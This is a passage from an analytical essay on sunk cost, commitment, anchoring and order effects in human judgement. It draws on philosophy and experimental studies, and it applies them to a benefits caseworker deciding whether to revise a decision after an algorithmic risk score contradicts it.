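The first premise is true of the amount spent, but the options may still differ in whether the spending achieved anything. The philosopher Thomas Kelly uses this difference in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004). Suppose people made sacrifices for a valuable project that they can no longer complete but someone else can. Finishing the project would keep those sacrifices from having been in vain, which Kelly calls redeeming them, and a person may reasonably want that.

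This objection denies that past costs are irrelevant. According to *Redeeming sunk costs* (2020), a summary of Kelly's paper, the objection applies even to someone who can foresee every consequence of each option, because she would still need to know who had sacrificed what to tell which option redeemed the sacrifice. The past cost is then part of the reason for acting, whereas in the search for the payment it was only evidence about the future.

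In *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, the philosopher Antti Kauppinen makes a similar argument about a person's own past. A lawyer who has recovered from addiction can work with either immigrants or young people who have drug problems, and expects to be equally happy and useful in both jobs. The second job would turn his worst years into a source of insight, which seems a reason to choose it. Kauppinen therefore counts a past investment as sunk only if nothing the person does now or later can significantly change its value for them. By that standard, $120 spent on a concert ticket is still sunk, because sitting through a concert the buyer no longer wants to hear doesn't make the ticket a better purchase.

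Weatherson objects that Kelly needs a fuller account of which past actions deserve redeeming. His example is the Boston Red Sox, who kept fielding a player on a $5 million salary long after he had stopped hitting well. Kelly's defence that no particular preference is irrational in itself is weak, because it would equally protect a preference for finishing only projects that began on a Tuesday. Kelly is more convincing on the argument that a country should continue a war so that its dead will not have died in vain. Critics can object that redeeming past deaths is not worth more lives, but they are then disputing how much redemption counts, not whether it can count at all.

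Ryan Doody (2020), in *The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy*, defends a less noble motive, the desire to look like a good decision maker. Someone who paid $100 for an opera ticket and would now rather stay at home feels some pressure to go. Doody's explanation is that staying at home would reveal that she would have been better off not buying the ticket, while going lets her appear to have wanted the opera all along. She would feel no pressure if a clerk had mistakenly given her the ticket in place of $100 in change, because the mistake would not reflect on her judgement. Nor would she wear a rented raincoat on a sunny day to get her money's worth, because wearing it could not hide that she had rented it for nothing. Doody argues that it is reasonable for people to want to look like good decision makers, since they depend on others choosing them as partners, and that they have come to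 want this for its own sake.

This may look like another argument from reputation, which gives a reason to continue that has nothing to do with honouring sunk costs. If unused opera tickets exploded, for example, going to the opera would be sensible for such a reason. Doody replies that the explosion is an accidental addition, whereas the wasted $100 is what makes staying at home look like a failure. He concedes that his defence does not cover someone who gives weight only to the cost itself, but he doubts that anyone does this. His claim that past costs are relevant therefore depends on a broad definition of honouring them, which includes the wish to hide a loss.

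### What this means for the caseworker

Doody accepts that honouring sunk costs is irrational for someone whose main aim is to make money, which is the aim business textbooks assume. A caseworker's job similarly limits which of her aims should count. She may want to look as though she was right all along, but that wish should not affect an applicant's benefits.

Kelly's argument does not give the reviewer a reason to keep her first decision either. She spent three hours on the file in order to decide the case correctly. If the decision was wrong, using her notes to correct it serves that purpose, and defending it does not. Wanting her work not to be in vain is therefore a reason to get the case right, even if that means reversing her decision.

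The argument from information is more useful to her. Suppose she judges an application sound and the model then gives it a high score. As in the earlier example, the odds that the application is misstated start at 1 to 4, and the score has a likelihood ratio of 4. If careful readers call 90% of sound applications sound, but also 10% of misstated ones, her judgement after a careful reading has a likelihood ratio of 1/9. If that judgement is independent of the score, the final odds are 1/4 × 1/9 × 4 = 1/9, a 10% probability of misstatement. With a quick glance, the rates might be 60% and 40%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2/3 and a final probability of 40%.

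Three hours of careful reading are evidence that her view is well founded, so she may be justified in resisting the score. If she glanced at the documents for ten minutes and spent the rest of the three hours formatting the file, the probability is still 40%, because she learned nothing about the applicant from the formatting. Time spent reading is also an imperfect sign of quality, since a reader may spend three hours on confusing papers and never quite understand them.

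A test for a sunk cost effect should hold the information gained fixed and vary only the investment. For example, two caseworkers might read the same documents equally carefully and take identical notes, but one takes three hours because the scans load slowly, and the other takes one. An algorithmic score that contradicts their decision should influence them equally. If the first caseworker is more reluctant to change her decision, the difference comes from the extra time she spent.

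The work still to do and the people who know about the decision must also be the same in both cases. Otherwise, a tidier file might make a second look quicker, or a caseworker might be protecting her reputation. Doody points out that it is not obvious whether "all else fixed" should include, for example, the guilt a person would feel about wasting a ticket. In a test of case review, guilt about wasted hours should be allowed to vary, since it is one way the hours already spent could influence the decision.

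*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* describes a comparison of this kind in mice. In a 1991 experiment, Maestripieri and Alleva put a male intruder in with mothers on the eighth day of nursing. Some mothers had raised four pups from birth. Others had raised eight, but the experimenters had removed four a few hours earlier. These two groups defended their litters equally hard, although one had cared for twice as many pups. Mothers that still had eight pups fought harder.

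A caseworker can apply a version of the test to herself by asking whether she would keep her decision if the same reading had taken a third of the time. She could also ask what she would do if a colleague had given her the notes, but that question is less precise because it removes her responsibility for the first decision as well as the time she spent.

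## Prior work on a case and later judgement of it

Researchers have mostly studied whether people who were involved in a case earlier judge it differently later, which is a looser question than the one about two caseworkers and slow-loading scans. They have looked at managers who rate employees they hired, bankers who review loans they made, and scientists who revise their reviews. Earlier involvement often shifts later judgement. In most of these studies, though, people had made a choice as well as done some work, so the shift may have nothing to do with the work.

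### Four causes that look alike

Suppose the caseworker has spent three hours on a file, noted that the application is sound and put the risk of a misstatement at 3%. A high score then arrives, and she barely changes her estimate. The reason may be the time she has spent, which would be a sunk cost effect. She may be standing by her view because she has put it on record, and would do the same if it had taken her five minutes to form. She may be anchoring on her own 3%. Or she may dismiss the score as a quirk of the model because she already leans towards paying. Psychologists call this information distortion, which means reading new evidence as more favourable to the option one already prefers.

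Her final answer does not reveal the cause. In the earlier example, a careful reading left the odds at 1 to 36, or about 3%, and a score with a likelihood ratio of 4 should have raised the risk to 10%. If she treats the ratio as only 2, she ends at about 5%. If she reads the score correctly but stops adjusting halfway, she ends at about 6%. Asking her how much more common such scores are among misstated applications would help distinguish the two causes, because only information distortion should make her answer to that question too low.

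| Cause | A change that should weaken the effect |
|---|---|
| Sunk cost | The same reading takes ten minutes instead of three hours |
| Commitment to a stated view | A colleague makes the first judgement |
| Anchoring on one's own number | She forms a view without putting a figure on it |
| Information distortion | She decides what a high score is worth before she opens the file |

The causes can also combine. Someone who wants to defend a recorded view may do so by reading the next document generously.

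### Rating people one has chosen

Much of the evidence comes from performance ratings. Angelovski, Brandts and Solà (2015), in *Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations*, describe two early studies. In one, from 1982, Bazerman, Beekun and Schoorman asked participants in a classroom to act as vice president of a retail company and promote one of three candidates to store manager. The participants then saw figures suggesting the manager was doing badly. They still recommended larger pay rises, saw more potential in the manager and forecast higher sales and profits than a control group that was told a predecessor had made the promotion.

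Both groups saw the same poor results, so the difference came from having made the choice. The experiment did not vary how much work went into choosing. It also could not show whether the people who had chosen were too generous or the others too harsh.

In 1988, Schoorman studied how supervisors in a large public-sector organisation rated their own employees. Supervisors gave higher ratings to people they had helped to hire and had wanted than to people whose hiring they had no part in. Researchers disagree about employees whom supervisors had helped to hire but had not wanted. Angelovski and colleagues report that these employees got lower ratings, though the effect was weaker. Kirkpatrick and Nezlek (1993), in *Escalation of commitment and nonorthogonal analysis of variance*, argue that Schoorman's original analysis, which found no such penalty, was correct and that a later reanalysis claiming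 one was flawed. Because nobody assigned employees to supervisors at random, the ones a supervisor wanted may simply have been better at the job.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Bias in Performance Ratings*, Slaughter and Greguras (2008) had 210 participants choose one of two candidates for a sales job, then return for a second session to rate a salesperson's performance. Participants rated the person they had chosen too favourably, but they did not mark down the person they had rejected.

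Angelovski and colleagues added expert grades as an outside standard. In their experiment, 120 students acting as managers each read six job candidates' answers to a short personality questionnaire and recommended one candidate. Each manager got that candidate, one he or she had passed over, and an employee who was there from the start. The three employees then read a two-page business case and answered two open questions about it. The manager graded the answers from 0 to 100, as did three experts who did not know whose answers they were reading. The table shows how far the managers' average grade exceeded the experts' in three of the four conditions, each with 30 managers.

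| Condition | Employee the manager chose | Employee the manager passed over | Employee already there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager gets fixed pay | 16.0 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Manager's pay depends on the experts' grades | 5.2 | −2.2 | 8.9 |
| Fixed pay, manager does the task first | 6.3 | 3.2 | 11.8 |

With fixed pay, managers clearly favoured the employee they had chosen. That favouritism disappeared in the other two conditions, where managers were most generous to the employee who had been there from the start. Angelovski and colleagues report a bias in all four conditions, but in these two it consists of relatively low grades for the employee the manager had passed over, and the evidence for it is weak (p = 0.06 and p = 0.07 on one-sided tests).

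The clearest pattern was among the employees already in place, who had not chosen anyone. When managers had fixed pay, these employees gave the chosen colleague 67 points on average and the passed-over colleague 53, although the experts gave both 56. The gap was about 11 points in each of the other two conditions. The employees had no decision of their own to justify, but they may have conformed to the manager's view or taken it as a sign of ability, even though a personality questionnaire is a poor guide to how well someone will analyse a business case. A second caseworker who sees a colleague's verdict on the cover of a file could make the same mistake without having spent any time on the case.

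Other results are mixed. Brody, Frank and Kowalczyk (2001), in *Prior commitment and the merit pay allocation process*, found that people who had helped hire an employee gave that employee more merit pay, despite evidence that the employee had not met the standard for it. But Russ (2004), in the master's thesis *Escalation bias in group decision-making*, found no escalation on any measure, whether individuals or teams did the rating. Morrison (2013), in another master's thesis, *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Managerial Decision Making*, ran a hiring simulation with 170 participants, and the results mostly did not support the predictions. If null results tend to stay in theses while positive ones reach journals, the published record makes the bias look more reliable than it is.

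Two experiments used eye-tracking to test whether earlier involvement changes what people look at. Kramer and Maas (2020), in *Selective Attention as a Determinant of Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluation*, had participants judge an employee from a report containing good and bad figures. Those who had recommended the employee's promotion gave higher ratings than those who had advised against it, but both groups divided their attention between the good and bad figures in the same way. Panggabean's thesis found that involvement in choosing a strategy steered people's search for information about how the strategy was performing. Information distortion is possible even when attention is equal, because two people can look at a figure for the same time and draw different conclusions from it.

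### Bad loans and new managers

Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, tested the role of responsibility outside the laboratory, using nine years of data from 132 Californian banks. Turnover among senior managers predicted larger provisions for loan losses and more write-offs of bad loans, but provisions and write-offs did not predict turnover. This counts against the idea that bad loans drove the managers out.

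A change of manager does not alter how much the bank has already lent, so the size of the sunk cost cannot explain the pattern. Personal responsibility can explain it, but so can self-interest, because a new manager gains by declaring losses early, while people still blame the predecessor. A departing manager may also take with her knowledge that would have rescued some of the loans, and her successor might then be right to write them off. Doering (2018) points out that a lender's personal ties to a borrower might help to resolve a problem loan as well as prolong commitment to it.

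### Reviewers who see a corrected paper

Peer review at computer science conferences resembles the caseworker's situation more closely. A reviewer reads a paper, records scores, sees the authors' reply and may then revise the scores, but seldom does. At one large conference in 2016, 1,193 of 12,154 reviews (9.8%) changed in score after the authors replied. The radiologists in the study by Fogliato and colleagues also rarely revised their provisional diagnoses. Neither finding proves bias, because the new information may not have justified a change.

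Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, therefore created a case in which changing a score was clearly justified. They recruited 108 computer scientists, mostly doctoral students, to review an invented paper during a 30-minute video call. The paper showed its main result in an animated chart, which worked for half of the reviewers. For the other half, it was stuck on its first frame, which showed almost no improvement over the existing method. After these reviewers submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, asked them to reload the page and let them revise their scores.

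If reviewers anchor on their first scores, their revised scores should stay below those of people who saw the working chart from the start.

| Average score | Stuck chart, first score | Stuck chart, revised score | Working chart from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Quality of the evaluation (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The revised scores were not significantly lower on either measure. Liu and colleagues expressed the difference as the probability that a random reviewer who saw the working chart gives a higher score than a random reviewer who first saw the stuck one, with ties split evenly, so 0.5 means no difference. For the overall score, this probability was 0.59 before revision and 0.50 afterwards.

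This null result is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the revised overall score runs from 0.40 to 0.61, which includes the 0.59 found before any revisions. For the quality of the evaluation, where the stuck chart had made a larger difference (0.64), the interval's upper limit is 0.59. This is better evidence against complete anchoring, but it does not rule out a partial effect. Liu and colleagues also departed from their registered plan, which was to compare only average overall scores. On that comparison, the reviewers closed about three quarters of the gap.

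The design isolates anchoring well because it removes most reasons for defending the first score. Reviewers could blame a broken web page, so revising did not mean admitting a mistake. They had also spent less than half an hour on the paper. A caseworker whose conclusion after three hours of reading conflicts with an algorithm's score has no such excuse, and the experiment did not test how she would react.

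### Files that change hands

If sunk costs affected people only through self-justification, a colleague's hours should not influence a caseworker who takes over the file.

*The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* (Olivola, 2018) reports eight experiments with 6,076 participants in which people honoured costs that somebody else had paid. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Other People’s Investments Can Elicit the Sunk-Cost Fallacy* describes several of the scenarios. In one, participants imagined being full after a few bites of a very rich cake. Either they or a friend had bought it, for $15 in a local sale or for $60 at a bakery 45 minutes away. People were more likely to finish the slice when the cake had cost more, whoever had bought it. In a later version, the buyer was a friend, an acquaintance from work or a stranger, and how close the buyer was to the participant made no clear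 difference.

These costs were imagined, and eating a cake is very different from judging an application. Two preprints are closer to that task because they study effort. *Evidence for an Interpersonal Sunk Cost Effect in the absence of Waste* reports four experiments with 1,481 participants. Another person's effort made people more likely to persist even when they could use the results of that effort for something else, so stopping would waste nothing. In one of the experiments, the other person's effort had more influence than the participants' own. It made no detectable difference whether the other person had made the initial decision alone or together with the participant.

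*Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* (2025) replaces scenarios with a task that participants carried out. People persisted more after putting in effort themselves, again when nothing would go to waste. In a second experiment, they persisted more after a partner had put in effort. They also persisted more when they believed the partner could see their decision, whether or not the partner had done any work.

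This matters for casework because reversing a decision need not waste the reading behind it, since the notes still help in reaching the right answer. If people persist anyway, neither dislike of waste nor self-justification can fully explain it. The remaining explanation is something like an obligation to the person who did the work, which could make a caseworker slow to overturn a conscientious colleague's decision.

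Olivola's results are compatible with the studies of promotions and loans, in which people were less attached to decisions they had inherited. Those studies compared one's own decision with someone else's, while Olivola compared large and small investments by the same person. A caseworker may be less attached to a file than the colleague who first judged it, but more attached than if that colleague had spent only ten minutes on it. Consistent with this, the third-person version of Arkes and Blumer's airline scenario weakened the effect without removing it. Giving the case to someone else may therefore help only partly. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon found only conditional support for this approach in a working organisation.

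### Advice to stop and advice that cost money

People who have invested in a project can still respond to advice against it. In *The impact of biased information and corresponding meta-information on escalating commitment*, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2015) gave participants in charge of a failing project expert advice either to continue or to withdraw. Participants followed the advice in both cases. They gave it less weight when they learned it might be biased. When they knew the experts were trying to manipulate them, they relied on it less but still could not ignore it completely.

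A high score on a file that the caseworker has cleared is also advice to withdraw her decision. The experiments suggest that people still consider such advice after committing themselves, and may even do so when they have good reason to distrust its source. The experiments do not show whether people would have followed the advice more readily if they had invested less. The advice also came from human experts, and people may not give a risk model the same authority.

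When people pay for advice, a sunk cost effect would instead push them towards following it. Gino (2008), in *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?*, asked 73 students to estimate the dates of events in American history and paid them 40 cents for each answer within ten years of the correct date. They could revise their answers after seeing another student's estimates. The advice was free for one set of 15 questions and cost $4 for another. The average weight of advice was 0.72 when participants had paid and 0.46 when they had not.

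Only 56% bought the advice, while 95% accepted it when it was free. It was a poor purchase, because buyers needed ten extra correct answers out of 15 to recover the price. The buyers may therefore have expected unusually much from the advice, although Gino found that they were no less confident in their own first answers than the other participants. In a second experiment, all 88 participants got the advice and had to pay for it in one of the two rounds. They gave the advice a weight of 0.62 when they paid for it and 0.42 when it was free.

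These differences are large and would matter to an agency that makes staff wait or fill in forms before they see a score, but the study is a weak basis for policy. Many Co-Authors' *Living #136*, which describes where the paper's data came from, has no statement from Gino, the sole author. In 2025, Harvard University revoked Gino's tenure after an investigation into data in four later papers. She denies misconduct. None of this shows a problem with the 2008 data, but an agency should want an independent replication before it designs a procedure around the result.

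### Work already done and work still to do

Unlike effort already spent, effort still to come should count under the forward-looking standard. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) varied it directly in *Bias in the Loop*, where they asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The screen attributed each figure to an AI system, but the researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in some of them. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one.

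People who had to enter the right value rejected fewer figures, so they missed more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer correct ones. Accuracy was 68% with this requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they had taken. The extra work changed the kind of mistake people made more than the number, which can matter a great deal in an office where wrongly refusing an applicant does more harm than wrongly paying one.

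The result provides no evidence about sunk costs, because the effort came after the decision to reject. It does show how office records can mislead anyone looking for sunk cost effects, since files that took a long time to read usually take a long time to read again. In the earlier example, reopening the file saved an expected three hours. If a second look takes as long as the first, reopening a thirty-minute file is clearly worthwhile, reopening a three-hour file breaks even, and a five-hour file should stay closed. Staff who reopen the short files and leave the long ones alone would then be responding correctly to the work ahead, although a manager might suspect a sunk cost effect.

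### An experiment on effort and a contrary score

None of the studies described here varies how much work a reviewer does on a case before seeing a machine recommendation. The closest is a proposal by Marx, Ampel and Lazarine (2021), *The Role of AI Agents for De-Escalating Commitment in Digital Innovation Projects*, to test whether advice from an AI system makes managers less likely to persist with failing projects. The proposed test concerns the effect of the advice rather than of the work that came before it, and the paper presents no results.

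The missing experiment would give all participants the same information and the same contrary score, and vary only whether their earlier effort went into the case they judge. Participants could begin by spending twenty tedious minutes typing codes to unlock scanned pages. For half of them, the codes would open the file they are about to judge. The other half would unlock a file meant for somebody else, and their own would already be open. Both groups would then be equally tired, and neither would have learned anything about the applicant from the typing.

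All participants would then read the same documents for the same length of time, answer comprehension questions, and record a probability that the application is misstated. The documents should point clearly towards a sound application, so that first estimates are low in both groups. Participants would then see a high score and an explanation of how much more common such scores are among misstated applications. They would give a final probability and say whether they wanted to reopen the case, which would take the same amount of work for everyone. If those who had unlocked their own file moved their estimates less towards the score, the difference would be a sunk cost effect.

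A second comparison could separate sunk cost from commitment to a stated view. Half of each group would make the first judgement themselves, and the other half would receive the same figure as a colleague's judgement. Resistance would suggest commitment if it depends on having made the judgement, and sunk cost if it grows with the typing in both halves. Anchoring would be harder to remove, because a colleague's figure can also act as an anchor, but it should be equally strong whatever the participants had unlocked. The experimenters could test for information distortion by asking participants afterwards how informative they thought the score was.

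The experiment would have to be large. A simple comparison of two groups at the usual 5% significance level needs about 63 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.50 standard deviations, the average for money in past research. It needs about 1,900 in each group for the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.09 standard deviations, like the one Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found with real payments.

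## The order of evidence in evaluative tasks

An experiment on past effort would have to show everyone the documents in the same order, because order alone can change a judgement. Psychologists have demonstrated this many times since the 1940s, but they have had trouble predicting the direction of the effect. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn reviewed 76 experiments in 1992 and counted 36 with primacy, 35 with recency and 5 with no effect. They proposed a model to predict which would occur, and many later studies test it.

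### First impressions from a list of words

Asch (1946), in *Forming Impressions of Personality*, read students six words describing a person. One group of 34 heard them from best to worst: intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious. Another group of 24 heard them in reverse. Most of the first group described an able person with some faults, and most of the second described someone whose faults hindered their abilities. Asch thought students interpreted the later words in light of the first ones, so that being critical seemed a strength after "intelligent" and a weakness after "envious".

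The effect was far from universal. When another 24 students heard the list in both orders, 14 said their impression had changed. Some of the other ten said they had waited for the whole list before deciding. The results were less clear with a second list, which began or ended with "evasive". For some students, hearing "evasive" last overturned their whole earlier impression.

Later researchers repeated the basic finding with rating scales but disagreed about the cause. Smith's (2009) doctoral thesis, *Order effects in assessments of sporting ability*, describes a 1963 experiment in which Anderson and Hubert told some participants that they would have to recall the words afterwards. Among these participants, primacy disappeared or turned into recency, which suggests that people had otherwise been paying less attention to the later words. The cause matters for casework because a reviewer who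 skims the last pages needs different help from one who reads them closely but interprets them in light of a first impression.

### The belief-adjustment model

Hogarth and Einhorn assume that a person holds a current belief, the anchor, and adjusts it when new evidence arrives:

new belief = old belief + weight × evidence

Belief runs from 0 to 1, and evidence runs from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly in favour). The weight on negative evidence equals the old belief, and the weight on positive evidence equals 1 minus the old belief. The full model also multiplies each weight by a constant for how sensitive the person is to that kind of evidence. I set both constants to 1 here. The stronger a belief is, the more it falls after negative evidence and the less it rises after positive evidence, which *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata,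 1993) calls a contrast or surprise effect.

Suppose the caseworker starts with a belief of 0.5 that an application is misstated. The bank statement counts as +0.6 and the landlord's letter as −0.6. If she reads the statement first, her belief rises by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to 0.8. The letter then lowers it by 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, to 0.32. If she reads the letter first, her belief falls to 0.2, and the statement then raises it by 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, to 0.68. She therefore leans towards payment if she reads the letter last and towards investigation if she reads the statement last.

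The caseworker's reaction is partly correct. Either document alone would move a belief of 50% by 30 points, which under Bayes' rule corresponds to likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/4. A ratio of 1/4 should lower a belief of 80% to 50%, but a belief of 20% only to about 6%, so the higher belief should lose more points. But she lowers her belief too far, from 80% to 32% instead of 50%.

With these weights, the gap between the two orders equals the product of the two strengths, here 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, whatever the starting belief. Two documents with strengths of 0.2 would produce a gap of only 0.04, so order should matter mainly when strong items conflict, and not at all when the items agree. A positive item closes a fixed share of the distance to 1, and closing 60% of the distance and then 20% of what remains gives the same result as closing 20% and then 60%.

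Hogarth and Einhorn distinguish this kind of task, evaluation, from estimation, in which a person treats each item as a value on the same scale as her belief and moves her belief part of the way towards it. If the item is a machine's risk estimate, the weight in the equation is the weight of advice. Order matters in estimation even when all the items are on the same side of the starting belief. Someone who starts at 50% and always moves halfway ends at 75% after seeing 70% and then 90%, but at 70% after seeing 90% and then 70%.

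### One judgement or several

These calculations describe a step-by-step response, in which the person gives a judgement after each item. Hogarth and Einhorn propose a different process for an end-of-sequence response, in which the person gives only one judgement after all the evidence. As Smith explains it, the first item becomes the anchor if the person has no earlier view. The person then pools the remaining items and adjusts the anchor once.

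Suppose a reviewer's file contains two documents worth +0.6 and two worth −0.6, and that the first one she reads leaves her belief at 0.8 if it is positive and 0.2 if it is negative. She is asked for her judgment once, after reading all four. With the positive documents first, the other three average −0.2, which lowers her belief by 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, to 0.64. With the negative documents first, she ends at 0.36, so the result is moderate primacy. If she had been asked after every document and adjusted each time, she would have ended at 0.15 with the positive documents first and 0.85 with the negative documents first, which is strong recency.

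The primacy effect depends on the reviewer having no view before she opens the file. If she started at 0.5 because of what she knew about such applications, and pooled all four documents, they would average zero and she would stay at 0.5 whichever order she read them in.

The predictions also depend on the difficulty of the material and the length of the series. Pooling is hard when the material is complex or unfamiliar, so people may adjust their judgment after each item even if they have to answer only once, which leads to recency. In a long series, people get tired and each new item is small compared with what they have already seen, which leads to primacy. Hogarth and Einhorn counted 2 to 12 items as short and 17 or more as long, only because past studies fell into those two groups.

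The table shows their predictions for mixed evidence, with the number of experiments in their review that found each result.

| Response and task | Prediction | Primacy | Recency | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once at the end, short and simple | Primacy | 19 | 5 | 3 |
| Once at the end, short and complex | Recency | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Once at the end, long | Towards primacy | 14 | 3 | 1 |
| After each item, short and simple | Recency | 0 | 16 | 0 |
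| After each item, short and complex | Recency | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| After each item, long | Towards primacy | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Hogarth and Einhorn designed the model to explain these results, so its close fit to the table does not test it. Another problem is that recency in a single final judgement can always be attributed to private adjustment along the way, and few of these experiments could check for it. The best-supported prediction is recency in short series with a judgement after each item, which all 18 experiments of that kind found.

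### Auditors, doctors and tax advisers

In *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*, Tubbs, Messier and Knechel (1990) tested an early version of the model on 251 experienced auditors, using detailed audit scenarios. In two experiments, the evidence was either all positive or all negative, and its order made no significant difference. Two more experiments used mixed evidence, in either two or four pieces. In one of these, order affected only auditors who responded after each piece, while in the other it also affected those who didn't.

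The researchers concluded that the results supported the model. Most of them did, but the auditors who gave a single judgement showed no order effect. Under the 1992 version of the model, they should have shown recency if an audit scenario counts as complex, or primacy if it counts as simple.

*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues, 1993) supports one prediction and contradicts another. It found more recency when conflicting items were further apart in value, as the product rule implies. Training people to understand the task and assess the evidence did not remove the effect. But when the same participants judged both orders, recency also appeared with items that agreed. The effect depended on how much the items differed in value, whether or not they pointed the same way.

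A simpler error could explain this. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* examines people who give too little weight to what they already believe. Its participants saw coloured beads from a hidden box and estimated which box it was. Underweighting the earlier belief produces recency, but raising every new bead's likelihood ratio to the same power does not. For example, the caseworker who took the square root of every likelihood ratio reached the same wrong answer in all six sequences.

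Suppose a reader instead takes the square root of her current odds each time, before multiplying by the new likelihood ratio. Starting from even odds, ratios of 4 and then 1/4 leave her at 33%, and the reverse order leaves her at 67%. The belief-adjustment model gives almost exactly the same results. The two accounts differ when both items point the same way. With ratios of 4 and 2, she ends at 80% if the stronger item came first and at 85% if it came last, while the belief-adjustment model for evaluation predicts no difference. The 1993 result favours the account in which readers underweight their earlier belief, or the averaging that Hogarth and Einhorn reserve for estimation. The auditors' results from 1990 fit the belief-adjustment model for evaluation better, although a gap of five percentage points would be easy to miss.

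Experience in the field does little to reduce order effects. In *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment* (1996), family doctors read about a patient with a history of lung cancer, a passing neurological disturbance and a normal brain scan. They thought a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply, was less likely when the cancer history came at the end than at the beginning. More and less experienced doctors both showed this recency effect, even when they gave only one judgement after reading everything, as the model predicts for complex material.

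In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, a study of ambiguous tax questions, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts found that the order of evidence affected only the experienced professionals, while the client's preference affected only the inexperienced ones. *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010) reports three experiments in which people learned from repeated feedback how an aircraft's route and identification related to whether it was hostile. The order of the two clues still influenced them despite this practice.

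### When people can explain the last item away

Studies of experienced air defence officers suggest that order effects also depend on whether people can explain away the latest information. In *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues set out to test the belief-adjustment model, including its claim that the same contrary item weakens a strong belief more than a weak one. *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, Adelman's summary of work with Patriot missile crews at a simulator in Texas, reports that both individual officers and two-person teams interpreted the same information differently when it came in a different order. They showed primacy if they could explain the latest information away and recency if they could not.

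An undeclared payment on a bank statement could be a wage or a friend repaying a loan. A caseworker who has just read a reassuring letter may decide it is a loan repayment, so the letter continues to influence the assessment. If the payment carries an employer's name and a payroll number, the caseworker has little room to reinterpret it, and the contrast with the letter may make it look even worse. The belief-adjustment model can account for this difference only if the strength of the evidence can depend on what came before.

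Research on sporting ability also finds more primacy than the model predicts. Smith describes a 2007 study by Greenlees and colleagues in which footballers and coaches watched eight clips of a player doing a passing drill. They rated the player higher when the successful passes came first, whether they gave one rating or several. Smith ran a similar experiment with ultimate frisbee players. Participants showed primacy when they gave a single rating at the end. Giving ratings along the way removed the order effect but didn't reverse it, and pauses of the same length without ratings didn't remove it.

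The model correctly predicts that more frequent ratings will weaken primacy, but it doesn't predict that the order effect will stop at zero. One possible reason is that viewers regard skill as fairly stable, so once a player has shown it, they can put later mistakes down to tiredness or bad luck. Evaluating people's performance doesn't always produce primacy, however. In another of Smith's experiments, an unrelated task halfway through the footage produced recency, perhaps because it separated the later clips from the first impression. Bond and colleagues also cite Highhouse and Gallo's 1997 study of personnel decisions as evidence of recency among judges trained in the task.

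### A criminal case in two orders

Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, provide the clearest recent comparison of the two ways of responding. They gave 159 people a summary of a criminal case, along with four items of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. The prosecution evidence came first in half of the conditions and second in the other half. Some participants judged the probability of guilt after every item, giving eight judgements, while the others judged it after each set of four, giving two.

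Participants who responded after every item gave a final probability of guilt that averaged 0.67 when the prosecution came last and 0.48 when the defence came last. Their verdicts also depended on the order. Participants who judged whole sets showed no significant order effect in probabilities or verdicts, and the order effect differed significantly between the two ways of responding.

The absence of recency in Qiao and Lagnado's study counts against the belief-adjustment model. Hogarth and Einhorn expect recency in complex legal tasks whether people give judgements along the way or only at the end, and these participants had also given one halfway through. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that the case may not have been demanding enough to make people adjust item by item. But the task would then count as simple, and the model predicts primacy for simple tasks, which they did not find either.

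They offer the story model, developed by Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, as an alternative. In this model, jurors fit all the evidence into a causal story, so the order of the two sides should make little difference. The experiment was not designed to test that explanation. An earlier study by Kerstholt and Jackson, which Smith describes, found a primacy effect in judgements of guilt made after all the witness statements, so the absence of an order effect does not generalise to all legal cases.

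Qiao and Lagnado also asked participants how likely each item of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were innocent. They used these answers and each person's previous belief to calculate what Bayes' rule would give. The item-by-item judgements did not differ significantly from the calculation at any single stage, but they did when all the stages were considered together.

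Bayes' rule gives the same final answer whatever the order of the evidence, so the order effect must have arisen because people's assessments of the items changed with the order, or because small departures from the rule added up over seven revisions. The first possibility matters in practice. A caseworker could combine the evidence correctly at every step and still show an order effect, because she judged the same letter to be stronger or weaker depending on when she read it.

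In a second experiment, people judged the first four items one at a time and the last four together. On average, they put the probability of guilt at 60.7% when the prosecution came last and 55.4% when the defence came last, which was not a significant difference. Qiao and Lagnado conclude that recency requires step-by-step judgement of the later evidence, but the result, from 93 participants, is less decisive than their conclusion suggests. By my calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 15 percentage points, which excludes the 19-point effect found in the first experiment but not one half as large.

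### How an early leaning changes later evidence

Information distortion pushes judgement in the opposite direction from the contrast effect. It gives the first items extra influence, because they create a leaning that biases how a reviewer interprets the rest. Asch had suggested something similar about the meaning of words, and later researchers found a way to measure the effect.

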